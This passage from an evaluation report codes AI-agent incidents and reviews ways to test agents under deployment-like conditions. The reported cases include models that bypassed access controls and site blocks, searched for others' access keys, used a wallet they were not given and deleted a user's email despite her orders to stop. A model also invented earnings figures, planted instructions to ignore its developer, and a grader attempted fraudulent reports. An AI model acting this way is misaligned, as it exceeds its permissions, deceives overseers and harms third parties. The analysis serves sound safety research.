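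OpenAI discovered the activity in mid-August while reviewing earlier training and evaluation runs. It told the government on 10 September, 84 days after the breach, by emailing a public inbox. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026) adds that the model had reached four Australian government systems in total. OpenAI has since acknowledged that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

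### Twelve incidents coded on the five properties

The table below codes these cases, others from OpenAI's disclosures, and several from earlier sections. In one of OpenAI's cases, a model kept trying to get 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website after the site blocked its request, and eventually bypassed the access controls. In another, a model searched public code for other people's access keys, tried to use disposable email accounts, and invented a company's earnings when it could not find them.

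In a third case, a group of agents uploaded a workbook to public file-hosting services so that other agents could retrieve it, despite instructions to use only local files. Finally, an unreleased model in OpenAI's Astra family wrote instructions into its own context summaries, including directions to ignore messages from the developer. OpenAI found 27 affected summaries.

These codes were assigned for this report, not by the organisations involved. "Helped" means the published account gives a reason to think the property contributed to the failure or made it worse. "Present" means the property existed but the account doesn't connect it to the failure. "None" means the property played no apparent part, and "unclear" means the account has too little detail to tell.

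| Incident | Setting | Interactivity | Dependency depth | Side effects | Horizon length | Environment feedback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Summer Yue's inbox | Ordinary use | Helped: her orders to stop did not work | Unclear | Helped: the agent could delete real email | Helped, if compaction removed her instruction | Unclear |
| GPT-5.6 deletions | Ordinary use | Unclear | Unclear | Helped: users lost files and databases | Unclear | Unclear |
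| Unusable computer, 2024 | Ordinary use | Unclear | Unclear | Helped: the agent could change system settings | Unclear | Unclear |
| Medicare portal | Inside OpenAI | Unclear | Unclear | Disputed | Unclear | Unclear |
| Hospital bed data | Inside OpenAI | Unclear | Unclear | None: the agent copied data | Unclear | Helped: the site blocked the agent at first |
| Invented earnings | Not stated | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Helped: the agent could not find the real figures |
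| Altered context summaries | Inside OpenAI | Unclear | Unclear | None | Helped: summaries carried the instructions forward | Unclear |
| Uploaded workbook | Not stated | Helped: other agents wanted the file | Unclear | Helped: the file reached outside services | Unclear | Unclear |
| AISI's cyber test | Test | Helped: agents reused each other's accounts | Present | Helped: agents could reach real people | Present | Helped: some tasks looked impossible |
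| Hugging Face attack | Test | Helped: agents shared plans and orders | Helped: plans relied on a false belief about the scorer | Helped: agents reached other companies' systems | Present | Helped: many tasks were impossible |
| False police tip | Test | None | Present | Helped: the form reached real police | None | None |
| Mythos 5's malicious package | Test | Present | Helped: later steps relied on an early decision that the internet was simulated | Helped: outside systems installed the package | Helped: the model's doubts faded over 1,400 actions | Helped: the model met obstacles and mixed signals |

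Side effects contributed to eight of the twelve cases, more than any other property. But this count is weak evidence of their importance, because an agent's mistake is much more likely to be reported as an incident if it affects something outside the task.

Environment feedback contributed to five cases. In these accounts, the agent could not finish its task by permitted means and looked for another way. This fits the evidence from ODCV-Bench and Anthropic's replays that obstacles can push agents towards breaking rules, although five hand-picked cases can't show how often that happens.

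Interactivity helped in four cases. In three of them, the other parties were agents, which the single-agent benchmarks leave out. The deceptive messages in AISI's test also show how an agent may respond when a person objects to its work.

Dependency depth is the hardest property to code, and eight of its twelve cells are unclear. Coding it requires knowing which earlier results the agent relied on, and news reports rarely include that information. The unclear cells reflect this missing evidence and do not suggest that depth matters less.

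Of the 60 cells, 27 are unclear. The four cases with no unclear cells all happened in tests, whose organisers had full records and published their findings. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* recommends that developers keep information that would help explain an incident and give it to investigators on request. It points out that an agent's written reasoning can help identify the cause, but the public usually sees only short extracts.

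Even a rating of "helped" is a judgement about one event. Replaying the run with a property changed is a better way to find out whether that property caused the failure. Of the accounts behind the table, only Anthropic's account of Mythos 5 reports such an experiment.

### What the counts leave out

We can't tell from OpenAI's 19 cases whether failures occur once in a thousand runs or once in a billion, because we don't know the total number of runs. We also can't calculate how much a property of the deployment raises the risk, because we have no data on the safe runs.

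Suppose that 80% of incidents happen in runs longer than an hour. If 80% of all runs are that long, length makes no difference. If only 8% are, the long runs are about 46 times as risky as the short ones:

(0.80 / 0.08) / (0.20 / 0.92) ≈ 46

The incidents are the same in both situations, so an investigator would need to code a random sample of ordinary runs for the same properties to tell the situations apart.

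The dates of incidents can also mislead readers about whether agents have improved. Most of OpenAI's 19 cases happened in May or June. Some improvement since then is likely, because OpenAI has blocked its models from the live internet during training and evaluation. But the company began a broad review only after the Hugging Face attack in July, and many cases took months to surface, so more incidents from later months could still emerge.

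The review also affects which kinds of cases appear. An OpenAI spokesperson told ITPro that the company prioritises cases by the type and severity of their impact on third parties (*OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*). An agent that quietly damaged its own user's files would rank lower.

Automated checks have gaps as well. In the hospital case, an AI grader marked some of the model's answers correct despite how the model had obtained the data. In October, another OpenAI grader tried to upload fraudulent reports about what it had found in an evaluation.

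Finding a case doesn't guarantee that anyone outside the company will learn of it. Fortune (2026) reports that in the German wiki case, unnamed OpenAI employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured employees. Employees can now appeal to senior leaders if colleagues overrule their request to disclose a case, but the final decision remains inside OpenAI.

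*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists seven ways in which reporting systems differ, including who submits reports, whether they can do so anonymously and how authorities enforce the rules. These choices affect how many incidents are reported, so a company that reports voluntarily could appear less safe than a competitor that does not report. The number also depends on how a system defines an incident, since some include near misses and others require actual harm.

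A rise in reported incidents in 2026 could partly reflect OpenAI's new policy, which is another reason to be careful with trends. In a statement reproduced in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company said it had historically treated misalignment as a research question and discussed it in publications such as system cards. Some earlier cases may therefore be in research documents that incident databases don't search.

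Many published accounts also omit basic facts. OpenAI did not name the website in the hospital case, so outsiders can't tell whether it was one of the four Australian systems that the company's model reached in the same month. Fried and Sabin date the earliest of the six September cases to October 2025, but Forlini dates the earliest of all 19 to January. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* describes the same six as observed in the previous six months, which may refer to when staff noticed the behaviour.

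### Whether faulty permissions explain the incidents

Many security experts argue, with good evidence, that basic controls could have prevented a lot of these incidents. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that a Meta model attacked a real company with the same name as a fictional target because the testing contractor, Irregular, had mistakenly left internet access open. The same mistake led to three of Anthropic's incidents. AISI's agents could not have contacted the software maintainers without the internet access that AISI gave them.

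On this view, the five properties matter less than keeping agents away from systems they have no reason to use. A company that reads about the Hugging Face attack should check its network settings before commissioning a more elaborate benchmark.

But open access can't be the whole explanation, because all 122 of AISI's runs had it and 112 passed without an unsanctioned action. The large difference between Mythos 5 and the other models suggests that the model matters too, although some of Mythos 5's runs influenced each other. Whether an agent with open access does harm depends on how it responds to the task.

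Some of OpenAI's models also recognised in their written reasoning that their actions might be wrong. On 26 June, a model in the GPT-5.6 Sol family found a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it. It questioned whether it had permission to use the wallet, reasoned that anyone could have stolen the money because the details were public, and made a payment. In the hospital case, the model repeatedly questioned whether its actions were ethical before continuing. Written reasoning is not a reliable guide to what a model believes, but these accounts suggest that the agents had some idea that they might be doing something wrong.

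Training could be part of the cause. Forlini quotes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who sees reason to believe that OpenAI's automated graders rewarded successful cheating they failed to detect, which would make similar cheating more likely in future runs. In the newsletter thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz accepts external controls as a useful extra defence but argues a model that gets around restrictions to finish its task has a more fundamental problem.

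OpenAI blames both its controls and its models. Kai Chen, a research lead on its alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that the controls had been inadequate and that the models had improved faster than expected. This is the most plausible explanation of the test incidents, since each one required both a gap in the controls and an agent that would exploit it.

Tighter permissions can help less in ordinary use, because the agent often needs the risky access to be useful. An agent that sorts email needs to remove messages, and one that maintains a server needs to change the server's settings. Backups and spending limits can reduce the damage, but the company still has to know how the agent behaves with the access it keeps.

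## Putting the missing properties into safety tests

To learn how an agent will use the access it keeps, a company has to test it under conditions like those of the job. Testers can create these conditions in five main ways, each of which can supply some of the missing properties.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Properties it can restore |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Faults in simulated tools | A task that agents can finish, and a schedule of faults | The change in the unsafe rate when a fault occurs | Environment feedback |
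| Containerised copies of services | Real software filled with invented data | A record of everything the agent changed | Side effects, environment feedback and dependency depth |
| Replayed transcripts | Recorded conversations or runs, cut off partway | An estimated rate for each kind of failure | Horizon length, and feedback up to the cut |
| Limited live trials | Real accounts, willing users and tight permissions | Real outcomes from a small number of runs | All five, within the limits of the trial |
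| Monitoring of real use | The records of real runs | Detected failures, and how often each condition occurs | All five |

### Simulated faults and copied services

A tester can measure the effect of a fault by running the same task with and without it. For example, the fault might be that an email agent's sending tool reports success while the message stays in the outbox.

Random faults are the easiest to add, but they rarely stop an agent for long. At the highest fault rate in AgentCE-Bench, a tool rejects 30% of calls at random, so five attempts in a row would all fail only about 0.2% of the time. In a real outage, every attempt may fail for an hour, and a missing permission blocks the agent until somebody grants it. A fault test should include these lasting obstacles too.

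The simulation can also be wrong. *Quo Vadis, World Modeling?* (2026), a paper on substitutes for real environments, warns that a confidently wrong substitute can be worse than none.

Containerised copies avoid much of this problem because the software is real. An order system in a container returns its own error codes, and cancelling an order also changes the linked invoice. But containerised copies take longer. Li and colleagues put the time at about 15 minutes with ToolEmu's emulated tools and about eight hours with a real sandbox. A tester also can't copy a bank's private systems, and the container holds no real customers or colleagues.

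A container protects outsiders only if it is sealed. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks external testers to verify the network settings before every cyber evaluation. They should also have the model try to escape under close supervision, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds.

### Replaying recorded work

When OpenAI has a new model continue a recorded conversation, the model inherits the conversation's length, the user's wording and any earlier errors.

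Replays also look less like tests. Williams and colleagues asked a model to judge whether records came from real use or an evaluation. It labelled at least 98.9% of runs from each group of traditional tests as evaluations, but only 5.4% of real conversations. It labelled replayed conversations as evaluations at a rate within a factor of 2.6 of the rate for real ones.

A replay stops working when the new model does something the old one didn't, such as asking the user a different question, because the recording contains no response to it. Williams and colleagues regenerated only one reply per conversation and found no meaningful improvement from simulating more. But that finding comes from chat, and an agent's first new action can change everything that follows.

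### Live trials and monitoring

A live trial can begin with the agent drafting messages for a person to send. Later stages might let it write to colleagues, and then to a few customers who have agreed to take part. Each stage restores more of the real side effects, but a trial this small is unlikely to reveal rare failures. *Quo Vadis, World Modeling?* also notes that real environments are expensive to use, hard to reset after a mistake and hard to run in parallel.

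Monitoring covers far more runs, but it finds many failures only after they have happened, and it can miss others. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents. The AI agent used for that search overlooked a set of transcripts containing a fourth. Anthropic then scanned 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that were flagged. This larger search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. Most companies could not afford to search on this scale.

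A monitor's blind spots can also distort a comparison between agents. Anthropic checked whether Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked the actions in the first three incidents. It would have denied 66% of Claude Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Claude Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal research model's. The research model's run looked unusually like an ordinary security exercise, which auto mode had instructions to allow. A company that counted blocked actions would have concluded that this run was much safer than the others.

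### How well tests have matched deployment

OpenAI has the best comparison of test results with later behaviour because it can repeat its measurements on real traffic after a release. Its forecasts from replayed conversations correlated strongly with the rates it later measured.

A harder test for replay's predictions is to beat the assumption that the previous model's rates will continue. For GPT-5.4, they beat it in only 11 of 20 categories of misbehaviour. Where rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, they beat it in eight of 11 categories. Replay therefore seems most useful when a new model behaves differently from the old one, which is also when a developer most needs a warning.

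These results cover ChatGPT conversations and exclude OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. For Codex, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's runs with GPT-5.4 itself and found rates of misbehaviour similar to those in real use. This suggests that their simulated tools were realistic, but it doesn't show that the researchers could forecast how a new model would behave.

In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested whether outsiders could make similar forecasts without OpenAI's private data. They had five newer OpenAI models write fresh replies to about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. On average, the forecasts were within a factor of about three of the real rates, and 95% were within a factor of about 11.

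The forecast errors were about 37 times larger for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely connected to agents, such as lying about tools or misrepresenting completed work, than for the other kinds. This is unsurprising, since about two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages. Tests therefore agree fairly well with deployment for chat, but that agreement is largely unproven for agents. Li and colleagues add that nobody has validated the agent safety benchmarks in their survey against data on real incidents.

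### Testing on the live internet

Live tests provide real side effects and real feedback, but they can harm people who never agreed to take part. Williams and colleagues describe this dilemma for unreleased models, since letting one act on live systems could cause the same harm that the testers want to predict. AISI's cyber exercise showed how agents treat a real software maintainer, but the maintainer had to fend off malicious code.

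Anthropic has moved towards sealed tests in stages. Since August, it has recommended running cyber evaluations without internet access by default. The prompt must state which systems are in scope, using an instruction ("You should not access the internet") rather than a claim about the environment. A monitor ends any run that goes out of scope. If outside evaluators need the internet to test an unreleased model, Anthropic works with them to check whether they can reliably detect and stop runs that go out of scope.

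In October, Anthropic went further and suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. The suspension covers all of them, according to Loupia (2026) in *Anthropic coupe l’accès à Internet de ses IA pendant leurs tests*, and will last until the company can guarantee control of its agents, according to Europa Press (2026) in *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA*. Anthropic does not appear to have announced an end to the suspension by early December.

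The suspension makes the tests safer for outsiders but less like deployment. For example, a sealed test would probably have scored the false police tip as a success. Models in sealed tests also have more reason to conclude that nothing is real, which can change how they behave.

OpenAI's Codex simulation offers a partial solution, because read-only network access let the simulated tools use real information without letting the agent change anything. Even read-only access still needs limits. The agent that breached Australia's Medicare statistics portal did so through a public reporting interface, so a simulator that forwarded every request could forward an attack.

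In September, Anthropic said it was adapting its evaluations to include runs of thousands of turns, tasks that are impossible as specified, and settings with several agents. These changes could add the missing horizon length, environment feedback and interactivity, but not necessarily dependency depth. Side effects would still be limited to what the testers had copied into the sandbox.

The plan for impossible tasks seems to conflict with Anthropic's August advice that evaluators should confirm every challenge is solvable, so that agents have less reason to go outside the scope. The two policies are compatible if testers use impossible tasks only on purpose, in an environment they have checked. If a monitor ends the run at the first forbidden attempt, the test can't show whether the agent would have stopped on its own or gone on to do serious harm.

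### The case for small, controlled tests

A test can be useful without resembling deployment. Researchers can change one thing at a time in a small controlled test, and others can repeat it. In a realistic run, so much happens at once that the cause of a failure may be impossible to identify.

In an experiment of this kind, Jackson and Khan of the Vector Institute showed four models examples of reckless financial advice and then asked unrelated questions, such as what to do about a child's allergic reaction. With the examples alone, Gemini-3-flash gave no harmful answers. When they added a line telling it to prioritise the pattern in the examples, 83% of its answers were harmful. For Claude-3-haiku, the same line raised the figure from 0% to 11%. The added line is clearly the cause because nothing else changed, though each percentage comes from only 18 answers and the models had no tools.

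Artificial tests may also rank models well. Sheahan and Carroll compared their WildChat results with published results from Petri, a tool that Anthropic uses to test models in invented deployment scenarios. The 11 models in both sets ranked in almost the same order (a rank correlation of 0.973).

Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations for this agreement. Ordinary conversations may reveal a general tendency that also predicts serious misbehaviour. Alternatively, Petri's overall scores may mostly reflect common faults, such as invented facts, even though its scenarios target rarer and more dangerous behaviour. If the second explanation is right, the ranking would be little help to a company worried about rare disasters.

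These are good reasons to keep controlled tests, but such tests can't measure how often a behavior occurs in deployment. Li and colleagues cite a scheming benchmark in which removing a single tool cut the rate from 59% to 3%. The comparison shows how much the tool matters, but neither figure is the rate in real use, which depends on how many deployed agents have such a tool and how often they face a similar situation. Developers can use controlled tests to find causes and check repairs, but they need replays or monitoring to learn how often those causes occur.

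### What a benchmark should report

Li and colleagues propose that every new agent safety benchmark report at least the following:

- the threat it tests and how much authority the agent has
- whether the environment is synthetic, emulated, containerised or live
- a score that combines safety with useful work
- how often agents refuse harmless tasks
- harm scores weighted by severity
- variation between runs, with 95% confidence intervals
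- how the makers checked any language model that acts as a judge
- how closely safety scores follow the models' general ability

The last item helps readers judge whether a high score reflects caution or just skill. But a benchmark could meet the whole standard even if its runs lasted ten steps and its tools never failed. Adding the five structural properties would make such gaps visible:

- **Interactivity:** who can act during a run, and how often they do
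- **Dependency depth:** the fewest turns in which a competent agent can finish
- **Side effects:** what the agent can change, and which changes the scorer examines
- **Horizon length:** the typical and longest runs in steps, tokens and hours, with the number of sessions and context compactions
- **Environment feedback:** which faults occur, how often, and whether the agent has a permitted way past them

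Each entry should also give the level from 0 to 2 and say whether it varies between tasks.

### A specification for testing an email agent

Suppose a company wants an agent to handle complaints in its customer inbox, with about 200 sessions a week. The specification should begin with the agent's authority. Jackson and Khan point out that an agent that drafts emails for review might score the same on a fixed benchmark as one that sends them by itself, even though they pose very different risks. This agent will send its own replies, so the company wants all five properties at level 2.

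| Property | How the test reaches level 2 |
| --- | --- |
| Interactivity | Simulated customers and a colleague write at any time, and the colleague sometimes withdraws an instruction |
| Dependency depth | The agent must look up the customer, order, shipment, courier's report and refund rule in sequence |
| Side effects | Replies reach simulated outsiders, and a cancelled order also changes invoices and stock |
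| Horizon length | The inbox outgrows the context window, and the agent continues the next day from its notes |
| Environment feedback | Some searches return partial results, and some "sent" messages never leave the outbox |

One case in ten is impossible, for example because the invoice a customer wants no longer exists. The agent passes these cases if it says that it can't complete the task.

The simulated tests run on a containerised mail server with no outside connection. A script compares the mailbox and order database before and after each run, and checks every outgoing message. Three language-model judges also review the run and vote, as in Jackson and Khan's evaluations. The judges don't see the agent's written reasoning, because such reasoning misled one of Anthropic's monitors. A run passes only if it meets the script's checks and a majority of the judges approve it.

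The programme has three parts:

1. **A test of causes.** The company runs 50 cases in six versions, with three attempts at each, for 900 runs. One version has every property at level 2, and each of the others lowers one property as far as the task allows. With 150 runs per version, the company would probably detect a fall in the unsafe rate from 10% to 3%, but not from 10% to 7%.
2. **A test of the rate.** The agent attempts 1,000 different cases once each, with every condition as common as it is in the company's records. If no run failed, the upper bound on the failure rate would be about 0.3%. That would still allow about 30 failures a year.
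3. **A live trial.** In 200 real sessions, the agent drafts replies and an employee decides whether to send them. A second person reviews the drafts later, since people often approve dangerous actions. The company also checks whether real tools fail and real customers interrupt about as often as in the simulation.

The costs below are illustrative, based on assumed rates of $6 per run for all model use, $60 an hour for office staff and $100 an hour for developers.

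| Item | Amount | Assumed cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Building the environment and cases | 300 developer hours | $30,000 |
| Test of causes | 900 runs | $5,400 |
| Test of the rate | 1,000 runs | $6,000 |
| Live trial | 200 sessions, each with half an hour of staff time | $7,200 |
| Human review of the scoring and drafts | 500 runs, at ten minutes each | $5,000 |
| **Total** | | **$53,600** |

On these assumptions, building the test costs more than running it. But lowering the upper bound to 0.03% would take another 9,000 runs without a failure. Those runs would cost $54,000, more than the whole original programme, and writing the new cases would add to that. The company might do better to spend some of that money on monitoring and to limit how many messages the agent can send before someone checks them.

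The company should repeat the tests whenever it changes the model, the harness or the agent's tools. Jackson and Khan warn against using individual test failures to rewrite an agent's instructions, because later scores may then show only that the agent handles those cases. If developers learn from failures in the rate test, they will need new cases for the next one.
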